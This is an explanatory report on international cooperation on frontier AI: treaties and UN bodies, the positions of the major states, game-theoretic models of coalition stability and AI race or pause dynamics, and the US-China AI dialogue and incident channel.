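# International cooperation on frontier AI among states outside the main treaties

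## Which international agreements on AI exist, and why are major powers outside them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Most of that work takes place in the United States and China. A United Nations scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The two countries share no treaty on frontier AI, and no treaty limits how capable frontier models may be.

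Three of the existing international agreements on AI aim at wide membership. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written a convention on AI. The United Nations has set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A UN weapons conference in Geneva decided in November 2026 to work on rules for autonomous weapons. The convention and the UN bodies are closer to partial agreements, meaning arrangements, binding or not, that some important states have not joined. None of the three amounts to a universal treaty regime, which would be a treaty open to all states, with bodies and rules built around it.

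### From signing to being bound

A treaty binds a state only after several steps. Negotiators first settle the text. A government then signs it, which shows that it means to join but does not usually commit it to the rules. The government formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in most countries requires approval from a legislature. The treaty must also enter into force, which normally happens once a set number of states have ratified it. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it. A signatory that has not ratified is not yet a party, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

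States can stand outside a treaty in four ways, and the differences matter for what others can expect of them.

- **Never signing.** India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and owes nothing under it.
- **Signing without ratifying.** The United States and China both signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and neither has ratified it.
- **Withdrawing.** The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.
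- **Following the rules without joining.** The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but since 1983 its stated policy has been to act in line with the convention's rules on navigation.

The Vienna Convention is an example of the last kind. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but still treats much of it as customary law.

### The Council of Europe convention

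The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law, but they can largely decide how to do so.

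The convention applies only narrowly to frontier AI. Under Article 3, parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely. The same article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that a company is still training would therefore mostly fall outside the convention until its release.

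Private companies build nearly all frontier models. The convention requires each party to address the risks from private actors, but lets it choose between applying the convention's own obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its existing AI Act, so ratifying added little to the law that companies in Europe already faced. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

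In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, twenty months after the EU signed. Between signature and ratification, the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification did not count toward those three.

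China, Russia and India have not signed the convention, and at present they cannot. It is open for signature to the Council's members, the EU and the non-members that helped to draft it. According to the AI news site Data Phoenix, these non-members included the United States, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Israel and Uruguay. Russia is no longer a Council member, having been expelled in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Other states can join only once the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. It is therefore slightly misleading to describe China as "staying out", because the convention is not yet in force and China could not have been invited.

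### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two new AI bodies, which are open to everyone but have no binding authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Global Dialogue, where governments and others meet to discuss policy. The UN meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that the EU's representative welcomed the consensus on the text. The United States did not call for a vote on it, although on the same day it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states and cast the only "no".

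The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees to the panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China and Russia voted in favour.

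The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United States attended at working level despite its objections, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced no commitments. Its formal result was a summary in which the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed areas of "emerging convergence" such as the promise of AI for development and the gaps between countries in computing power and skills.

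States agreed on little when it came to the harder subjects. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed the national statements. They found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. They also found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. They thought access to the technology was the theme that could yield commitments. This fits the written submissions made before the meeting, in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues note, while most other groups put safety first.

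The Dialogue largely excluded military uses from the start. Secretary-General António Guterres described it as being "about civilian AI", but warned that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The panel presented evidence, but its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's members serve until February 2029, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

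### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human control. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom, so unlike the Council of Europe convention, it already includes the main military powers. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV.

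They have used that power before. In December 2021 a majority of the parties wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States instead offered talks on a voluntary "code of conduct". Under a later mandate, quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), an expert group was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, with the type of instrument left open.

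The parties met again in November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. A month earlier, 163 states in the General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). On the first day in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States then proposed five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to begin negotiating a rulebook.

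States reached the compromise at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November. It gives them two years to "elaborate" a possible accord, whose rules could be binding or optional, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. It goes further than the 2021 result, which gave the subject ten days of discussion in the following year, but a state that dislikes the draft in 2028 will still be able to block it. Any rules that emerge will govern how weapons choose and strike targets, so a government could obey them all and still build more capable general-purpose models.

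### Where the main states stand

The table shows the positions of six governments. The EU can join treaties in its own right but has no vote in the General Assembly, where its member states vote separately.

| | Council of Europe convention (October 2026) | Appointment of the UN panel (February 2026) | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Against | Against the October 2026 resolution; wants nonbinding guidelines |
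| China | Not a signatory; not yet eligible | In favour | Not among the five opponents in October 2026; in 2021 supported a ban on use only |
| Russia | Not a signatory; not yet eligible | In favour | Against the October 2026 resolution; held up the Geneva agenda |
| EU | Ratified May 2026 | No vote; welcomed the panel | No vote; Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed negotiations |
| India | Not a signatory; not yet eligible | Neither opposed nor abstained | Not among the five opponents in October 2026; helped to block negotiations in 2021 |
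| United Kingdom | Signed, not ratified | In favour | Not among the five opponents in October 2026 |

Governments' participation varies from one agreement to another. The United States has signed the only binding treaty but voted against a panel that has no binding powers. China voted for the panel and has not signed the treaty. Their reasons for staying out therefore need to be considered one by one.

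### Why they stay out

One obstacle is specific to the United States. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, so 34 senators can block any treaty in a full Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Presidents often avoid the problem by making executive agreements, which do not need that vote, or political commitments, which are promises between governments without legal force. Both are quicker to make but easier for a later president to abandon. The two-thirds rule makes binding AI treaties harder for any president, but it does not explain American policy in 2026, because the present administration is not seeking such treaties. The news report *Artificial intelligence* quotes Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation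 to the AI summit in New Delhi, as saying there that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

Washington's stated reasons have more to do with keeping a lead. In the February debate, its representative told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". At home, an executive order of June 2026 likewise set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Since the US government will not license its own developers, it has little reason to accept an international body that might. On autonomous weapons, however, the United States was already asking for a voluntary code in 2021, under President Biden, so a change of president would not necessarily bring it into a binding agreement on them.

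China does not face the Senate problem, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification and the Communist Party's leadership faces no organised opposition there. Chinese officials say they fear rules that would keep China behind. In October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. From Beijing's perspective, a limit on frontier AI agreed now could lock in an American advantage that the export controls are meant to preserve. China has 15% of the largest machines' total computing power, so it has good reason to worry about this, though it may also have other motives for making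 the argument.

China's requests to the UN reflect the same concern. Its representative urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the July Dialogue that unequal infrastructure leaves developing countries without the means to audit AI systems or set standards, and that China was helping them through the UN. Wang and Chen (2026) reported the remarks for the state news agency Xinhua in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. Song spoke as an expert, not for the government, but his argument closely matches the official one.

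Supporting the UN has so far required little of China, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can restrain anyone. Autonomous weapons are a better test, and China has been more guarded about them. In 2021 it backed a ban on their use alone, which would leave states free to develop and produce them. A Chinese position paper of 2018 also defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly: they would have to be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own functions. Hardly any weapon that an army would want meets all five conditions. Like the United States, China wants to keep its freedom to develop these weapons, but it has been less blunt about this and has not joined the small group of states voting "no".

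Distrust of the venue can also keep states out, even when a body has almost no power. The United States objected to the UN panel on the grounds that the UN had no business in the field and should return to its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The panel cannot regulate and its chairs will not make recommendations, so the burden of complying cannot have been the objection. China prefers the UN, where developing countries form a majority and often side with it. Its 2023 initiative supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution for AI, though Beijing is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia accused the EU of "politically motivated statements" in Geneva. Ukraine abstained on the scientific panel because one member was a Russian who, Ukraine said, had close ties to Russian state institutions.

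Governments may also doubt that anyone can check whether a rival is complying. The United States raised this objection in 2001, when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of negotiations. The American negotiator Donald Mahley said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Biological laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment serves medicine and weapons, and AI is harder still. A drone that needs a human to approve each strike may differ only in its software from one that does not. A data centre training a commercial model looks much like one training a military model, and an inspector with enough access to tell them apart might also be able to steal the design. A state that expects its rivals to cheat undetected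 will see a treaty as a limit on itself alone, and a state that is ahead has the most to lose from being the only one to comply.

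## When does an agreement among only some states hold?

A government can refuse to join an agreement and can usually leave one it has joined, since no court or police force can stop it. An agreement among sovereign states therefore lasts only while each member prefers staying to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built a theory on this and concluded that when many countries share a problem, such agreements do little better than no agreement at all.

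Economists consider a coalition of states stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outside state would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to work by d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983 on price-fixing cartels. Each firm in a cartel wants the others to keep their prices high while it undercuts them.

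### A worked example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states each choose a level of restraint, q, such as how far to cut emissions or slow down a dangerous technology. Every state gains 1 from each unit of restraint, whoever provides it, and loses q²/2 from its own. A state acting alone increases its restraint until the marginal loss, q, equals the gain of 1, so it stops at q = 1. With no agreement, all ten do this, and each gets 10 − 1/2 = 9.5.

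Suppose m of the states form a coalition and choose what is best for the members together. An extra unit from any member is worth 1 to each of the m members, so each member chooses q = m. The coalition supplies m² units, and the 10 − m outsiders supply one each. Net of its cost of m²/2, each member's payoff is m²/2 + 10 − m.

If a member leaves, it goes back to q = 1, and the m − 1 remaining members each reduce their restraint to m − 1. The leaver then gets (m − 1)² + 10 − m + 1/2. A member is at least as well off staying only when (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0, so the coalition can hold with at most three members.

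| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Total restraint by all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 100 |

If all ten states joined, each would get a net benefit of 50, more than five times what it gets with no agreement. But any one of them could raise its net benefit to 81.5 by leaving. Total restraint would fall from 100 to 82, so the leaver would lose 18 in benefits, but the burden of its own restraint would fall from 50 to 0.5.

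Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the same limit of three countries and shows that it does not depend on how serious the problem is. Greater harm makes membership more valuable, but it also makes members demand more of each other, and the two effects cancel out. The limit does depend on the shape of the costs and benefits, and Grabisch and colleagues cite a version in which up to four countries join.

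Real treaties are often much larger than models predict, which economists have called a paradox. One explanation is that large treaties tend to ask for little. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) shows why with a simpler model in which a state either cooperates or does not. Suppose each state that cooperates gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. Two cooperating states would each lose 0.5, while three would each gain 0.5. An agreement among three states can hold because the other two would stop cooperating if one left, but a fourth state would be better off staying out.

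If cooperating cost each state 199.5 instead, states would come out ahead only if all 200 took part. All 200 would stay, since the agreement would end if any state left, but each would gain only 0.5. At the lower cost of 2.5, each state would gain 197.5 if all 200 cooperated, but only three would take part. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an example of broad but shallow cooperation, since many states attend but make no commitments.

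### What makes a larger coalition possible

Differences between states can enlarge a coalition without making it more useful. Grabisch and colleagues report a finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large environmental coalitions hold only if they include countries that benefit greatly from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Those members cut their emissions very little. A frontier AI treaty made up mostly of states without frontier developers would have the same weakness.

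In the example, side payments can't hold a four-member agreement together unless some states are already committed to staying. Three members could pay a fourth state 1.5 to join, at a cost of 0.5 each, and each would still get 13.5 instead of 11.5. But each of the three could then get 15.5 by leaving. Keeping all four in would take 62, and they have only 56 to share. Side payments do more when states differ, because a state that gains a lot from restraint can pay one that gains little.

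In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) gets a more hopeful result from a model with different rules. States can build larger agreements on top of smaller ones and make unlimited side payments, and ending a smaller agreement also ends the larger one built on it. Under these rules, an agreement that includes every state lasts once it exists. Reaching one is harder, because states may quarrel over their shares. Heitzig proves that they reach it if there are only three states, or if the quarrel is small compared with what each stands to gain.

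Another device is a minimum-participation clause, which sets the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. Suppose the ten states require all ten. A state that refuses then gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it joins and gets 50. But if one state refused, the other nine might drop the clause, because they would then get 41.5 each instead of 9.5. The threshold in the Council of Europe's AI convention is too low to put much pressure on any state.

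Trade penalties lower the payoff from leaving. In the example, the penalty must be at least 1.5 to keep four states in the agreement and at least 31.5 to keep all ten. Imposing it must also be worthwhile for the remaining members, since cutting off trade hurts both sides. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-parties, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable deterrent.

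Leaving can hurt a country in other ways. In Harstad's model, members respond to a departure by signing only a short agreement. Countries invest less in clean technology before a new round of bargaining, because those that have already invested face demands for deeper cuts. The country that left suffers from the others' low investment, so fewer countries want to leave. Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging a country for leaving can make a larger coalition stable.

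A state can stay in a treaty and still break it. Barrett argues that a treaty strong enough to stop states from leaving will also stop them from cheating, because a state that cheats can do no more damage than one that has left. Harstad notes that the others can respond at once when a state leaves openly, whereas a state that cheats benefits from their restraint until they notice. Harstad's point carries more weight for AI, because a government or company may be able to hide a training run for some time.

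### Two powers and one lead

Free riding is a much smaller problem between two states. If the example had only two states, each would choose q = 2 under an agreement and get 2, compared with 1.5 without one. If either state left, there would be no agreement left for it to free ride on. An agreement between the United States and China would also cover most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

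Models of AI races also suggest that competitors show more restraint when there are fewer of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each of N competing labs takes account of only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, which is half with two labs and a tenth with ten. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), find that more competitors mean more resources for speed and fewer for safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value to them of reaching the goal is negative. Both papers are about companies, however, and several frontier companies compete within the United States alone. Two governments would therefore get the benefit of small numbers only if each could control its own developers.

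Rivalry makes these agreements harder to sustain. In the example, a state does not mind if another does better. Suppose instead that two states care only about the difference between their payoffs. Mutual restraint then gives each of them 0, the same as no agreement, so they have no reason to make one. A state that secretly drops back to q = 1 while its rival stays at 2 finishes 1.5 ahead. Governments rarely think in purely relative terms, but the closer they come to it, the less they gain from an agreement and the more they gain from cheating on it.

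A shared danger weakens the incentive to race, because a lead is worthless after a catastrophe that destroys both sides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks of this kind to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. How large the danger must be for states to cooperate depends on what the winner stands to gain.

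### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the danger must be before two self-interested states will pause. Each state chooses once whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk of its own. A safe win is worth 1, and four quantities determine the rest:

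- **Capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead, which sets its chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of lost control (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how loosely the capability gap determines who wins.

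A mutual pause is stable if each state prefers to pause when the other does. For each state this requires C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))p − 1, where p is its rival's chance of winning when both pause. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, C must be at least 1.59, meaning each must regard a loss of control as at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Below 1.59, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86, in what they call the world of trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Above 8.86, in what they call safe harmony, each will pause whatever the other does.

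The fourth world, subversion, occurs only when one side is clearly ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, then for values of C between 1.35 and 3.56 the leader pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. The paper associates preemption with rivals that are nearly level. But under its formula, a mutual pause is easiest at exact parity, because the further behind a laggard is, the more it gains from rushing.

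Lower stakes considerably help an agreement hold. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold between equal states from 1.59 to 0.81, and doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues interpret the second change as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the model one side always wins, so the uncertainty is about which one.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Each state in the model chooses only once, so the model cannot show whether a pause would survive cheating or a change of government. It also has only two players, and the paper predicts that a third would leave less room for a pause.

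Some argue that governments increasingly see the danger from AI as serious, citing expert warnings, the first AI safety summits, the safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024, and the Biden administration's order on AI safety. This evidence is weaker than it was, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and his administration opposes global governance of AI.

### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

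*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that watch and respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

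The firms are racing when both go at full speed, and pacing when both keep to speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

λeff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λeff, the effective hazard, is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's changing risk. 1 − g is the speed each firm gives up by pacing. A firm loses α − β per unit of speed it gives up, rather than the full α, because its rival slows down too.

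With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the condition is λeff ≥ 0.5. If the firms also discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit. Racing is worth more than pacing when the effective hazard is 0.3 (0.43) and less when it is 0.9 (0.34).

Once both firms are better off pacing, pacing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. But racing can be an equilibrium too. A firm that slows down while its rival races on loses the full α for each unit of speed it gives up. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only under a stricter condition, λeff > (1 − g)α, which here means a hazard above 1. At hazards between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race because each expects the other to. This is close to Roussel and colleagues' world of trust. An agreement could help most here, by changing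 what each side expects.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is ahead slows down or stops while the other races to catch up, and the two pace together only once they are level. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept this. The leader will wait only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new AI models stay secret for a fixed time before release, so a firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than 0.61 time units. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.09. These units do not correspond to months or years, so the result shows only that secrecy matters more when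 the perceived danger is lower. If λeff is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any delay.

In this version, a secret model is harmless until its release, which leaves out accidents inside a laboratory. The speed of safety research is also fixed, so neither firm can make pacing safer by spending more on that research. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents an earlier model by the same authors, in which stopping is irreversible. There, poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition: each firm would stop if the other did, but holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

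*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause between two governments, either of which could secretly resume development. One is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a paused leader, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. Each government values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. At the start, monitoring with a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it, because getting caught means returning to the race.

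However, chips keep accumulating during the pause. After 24 months, a follower that cheats would need only 5.74 months to catch up, so monitoring has to detect cheating much faster. In Gan's example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8.

Agreements between near-equal rivals are harder to sustain in this model. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost the agreement cannot begin. Unequal stakes also weaken the agreement. If the leader expects 55% of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

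A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to sustain. Gan's game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race. When Gan raises this to 80%, the figure in the AI scenario behind the model, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. No agreement can then hold for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, so the dates illustrate how the problem works and do not predict how long a treaty would last.

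### When would the leader sign?

A country that expects to win has less reason to make an agreement in the first place. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine this choice as part of a proposal for AI chips that could prove how their owners use them. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, a state with a chance w of winning prefers the agreement when

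U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

The paper takes U = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as reasonable values. With these values, a state already in the agreement will stay unless its chance of winning by cheating is above 74%. Fast detection should keep the chance below that, since a cheating state would have little time to build a lead.

The same condition determines whether a leader joins. A leader with an 80% chance of winning signs only if U × (1 − d) is below 1.25. With Aarne and Petrie's values it is 1.35, so the leader would refuse. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if it valued winning at less than about 1.39. If it valued winning at 2, it would sign only if it put the risk above 37.5%. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such a leader might join "given plausible values", which is true, but the values must be more favourable to joining than those in their example.

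The model may also make the agreement look too attractive, because it assigns a value of 0 to losing safely to another country. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer such a defeat to destruction by AI. If a safe defeat were worth 0.5, the expected value of racing for this leader would rise from 1.08 to 1.17. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with one estimate of the risk, so it cannot show what happens when a president, a legislature and the companies disagree about that risk.

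The laggard can offer the leader better terms than an equal agreement. In the original example, an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader and a race is worth 1.08, so the leader would accept an agreement worth slightly more than 1.08. The laggard has only a 20% chance of winning a race and expects just 0.27 from it, so it could concede a lot and still do better than by racing. But neither side knows these numbers, and a leader that overestimates its chances will ask for more than the laggard is willing to give.

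## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, and none of them requires either government to limit or slow AI development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

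Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the group did not meet again.

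In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment included no way to verify compliance. It was easy to make, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

President Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aim more narrowly, as best practices to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors.

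Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng worked on the details in New York on 20 September. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Bessent said after the meeting that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had also proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports that the risks discussed included cyberattacks by non-state actors and loss of control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

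After Geneva, responsibility for the talks passed to Bessent and He, who also run the tariff negotiations. China Youth Online's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026) describes the September session as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations. This arrangement means that two senior officials who see each other often handle AI. It also ties AI safety to a trade truce that expires in January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt both.

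The two governments agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. They announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

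In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

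The next session of the dialogue was due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin described the session as upcoming in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government appears to have confirmed by early December that the session took place.

### What is in writing

The two governments published separate accounts of the September summit. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American points, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese ones. The table compares these points with what each side reported in November.

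| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to exchange views on risks and benefits | "China-US AI Dialogue", for the same purpose |
| Next session (September) | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel (September) | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
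| Human control (November) | No major military operation without a human involved, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control, according to Xi |

The American and Chinese accounts from September differ mainly in what they call the technology. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence, so the American wording does not limit the channel to systems that exceed human ability. Beijing kept using "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the new term.

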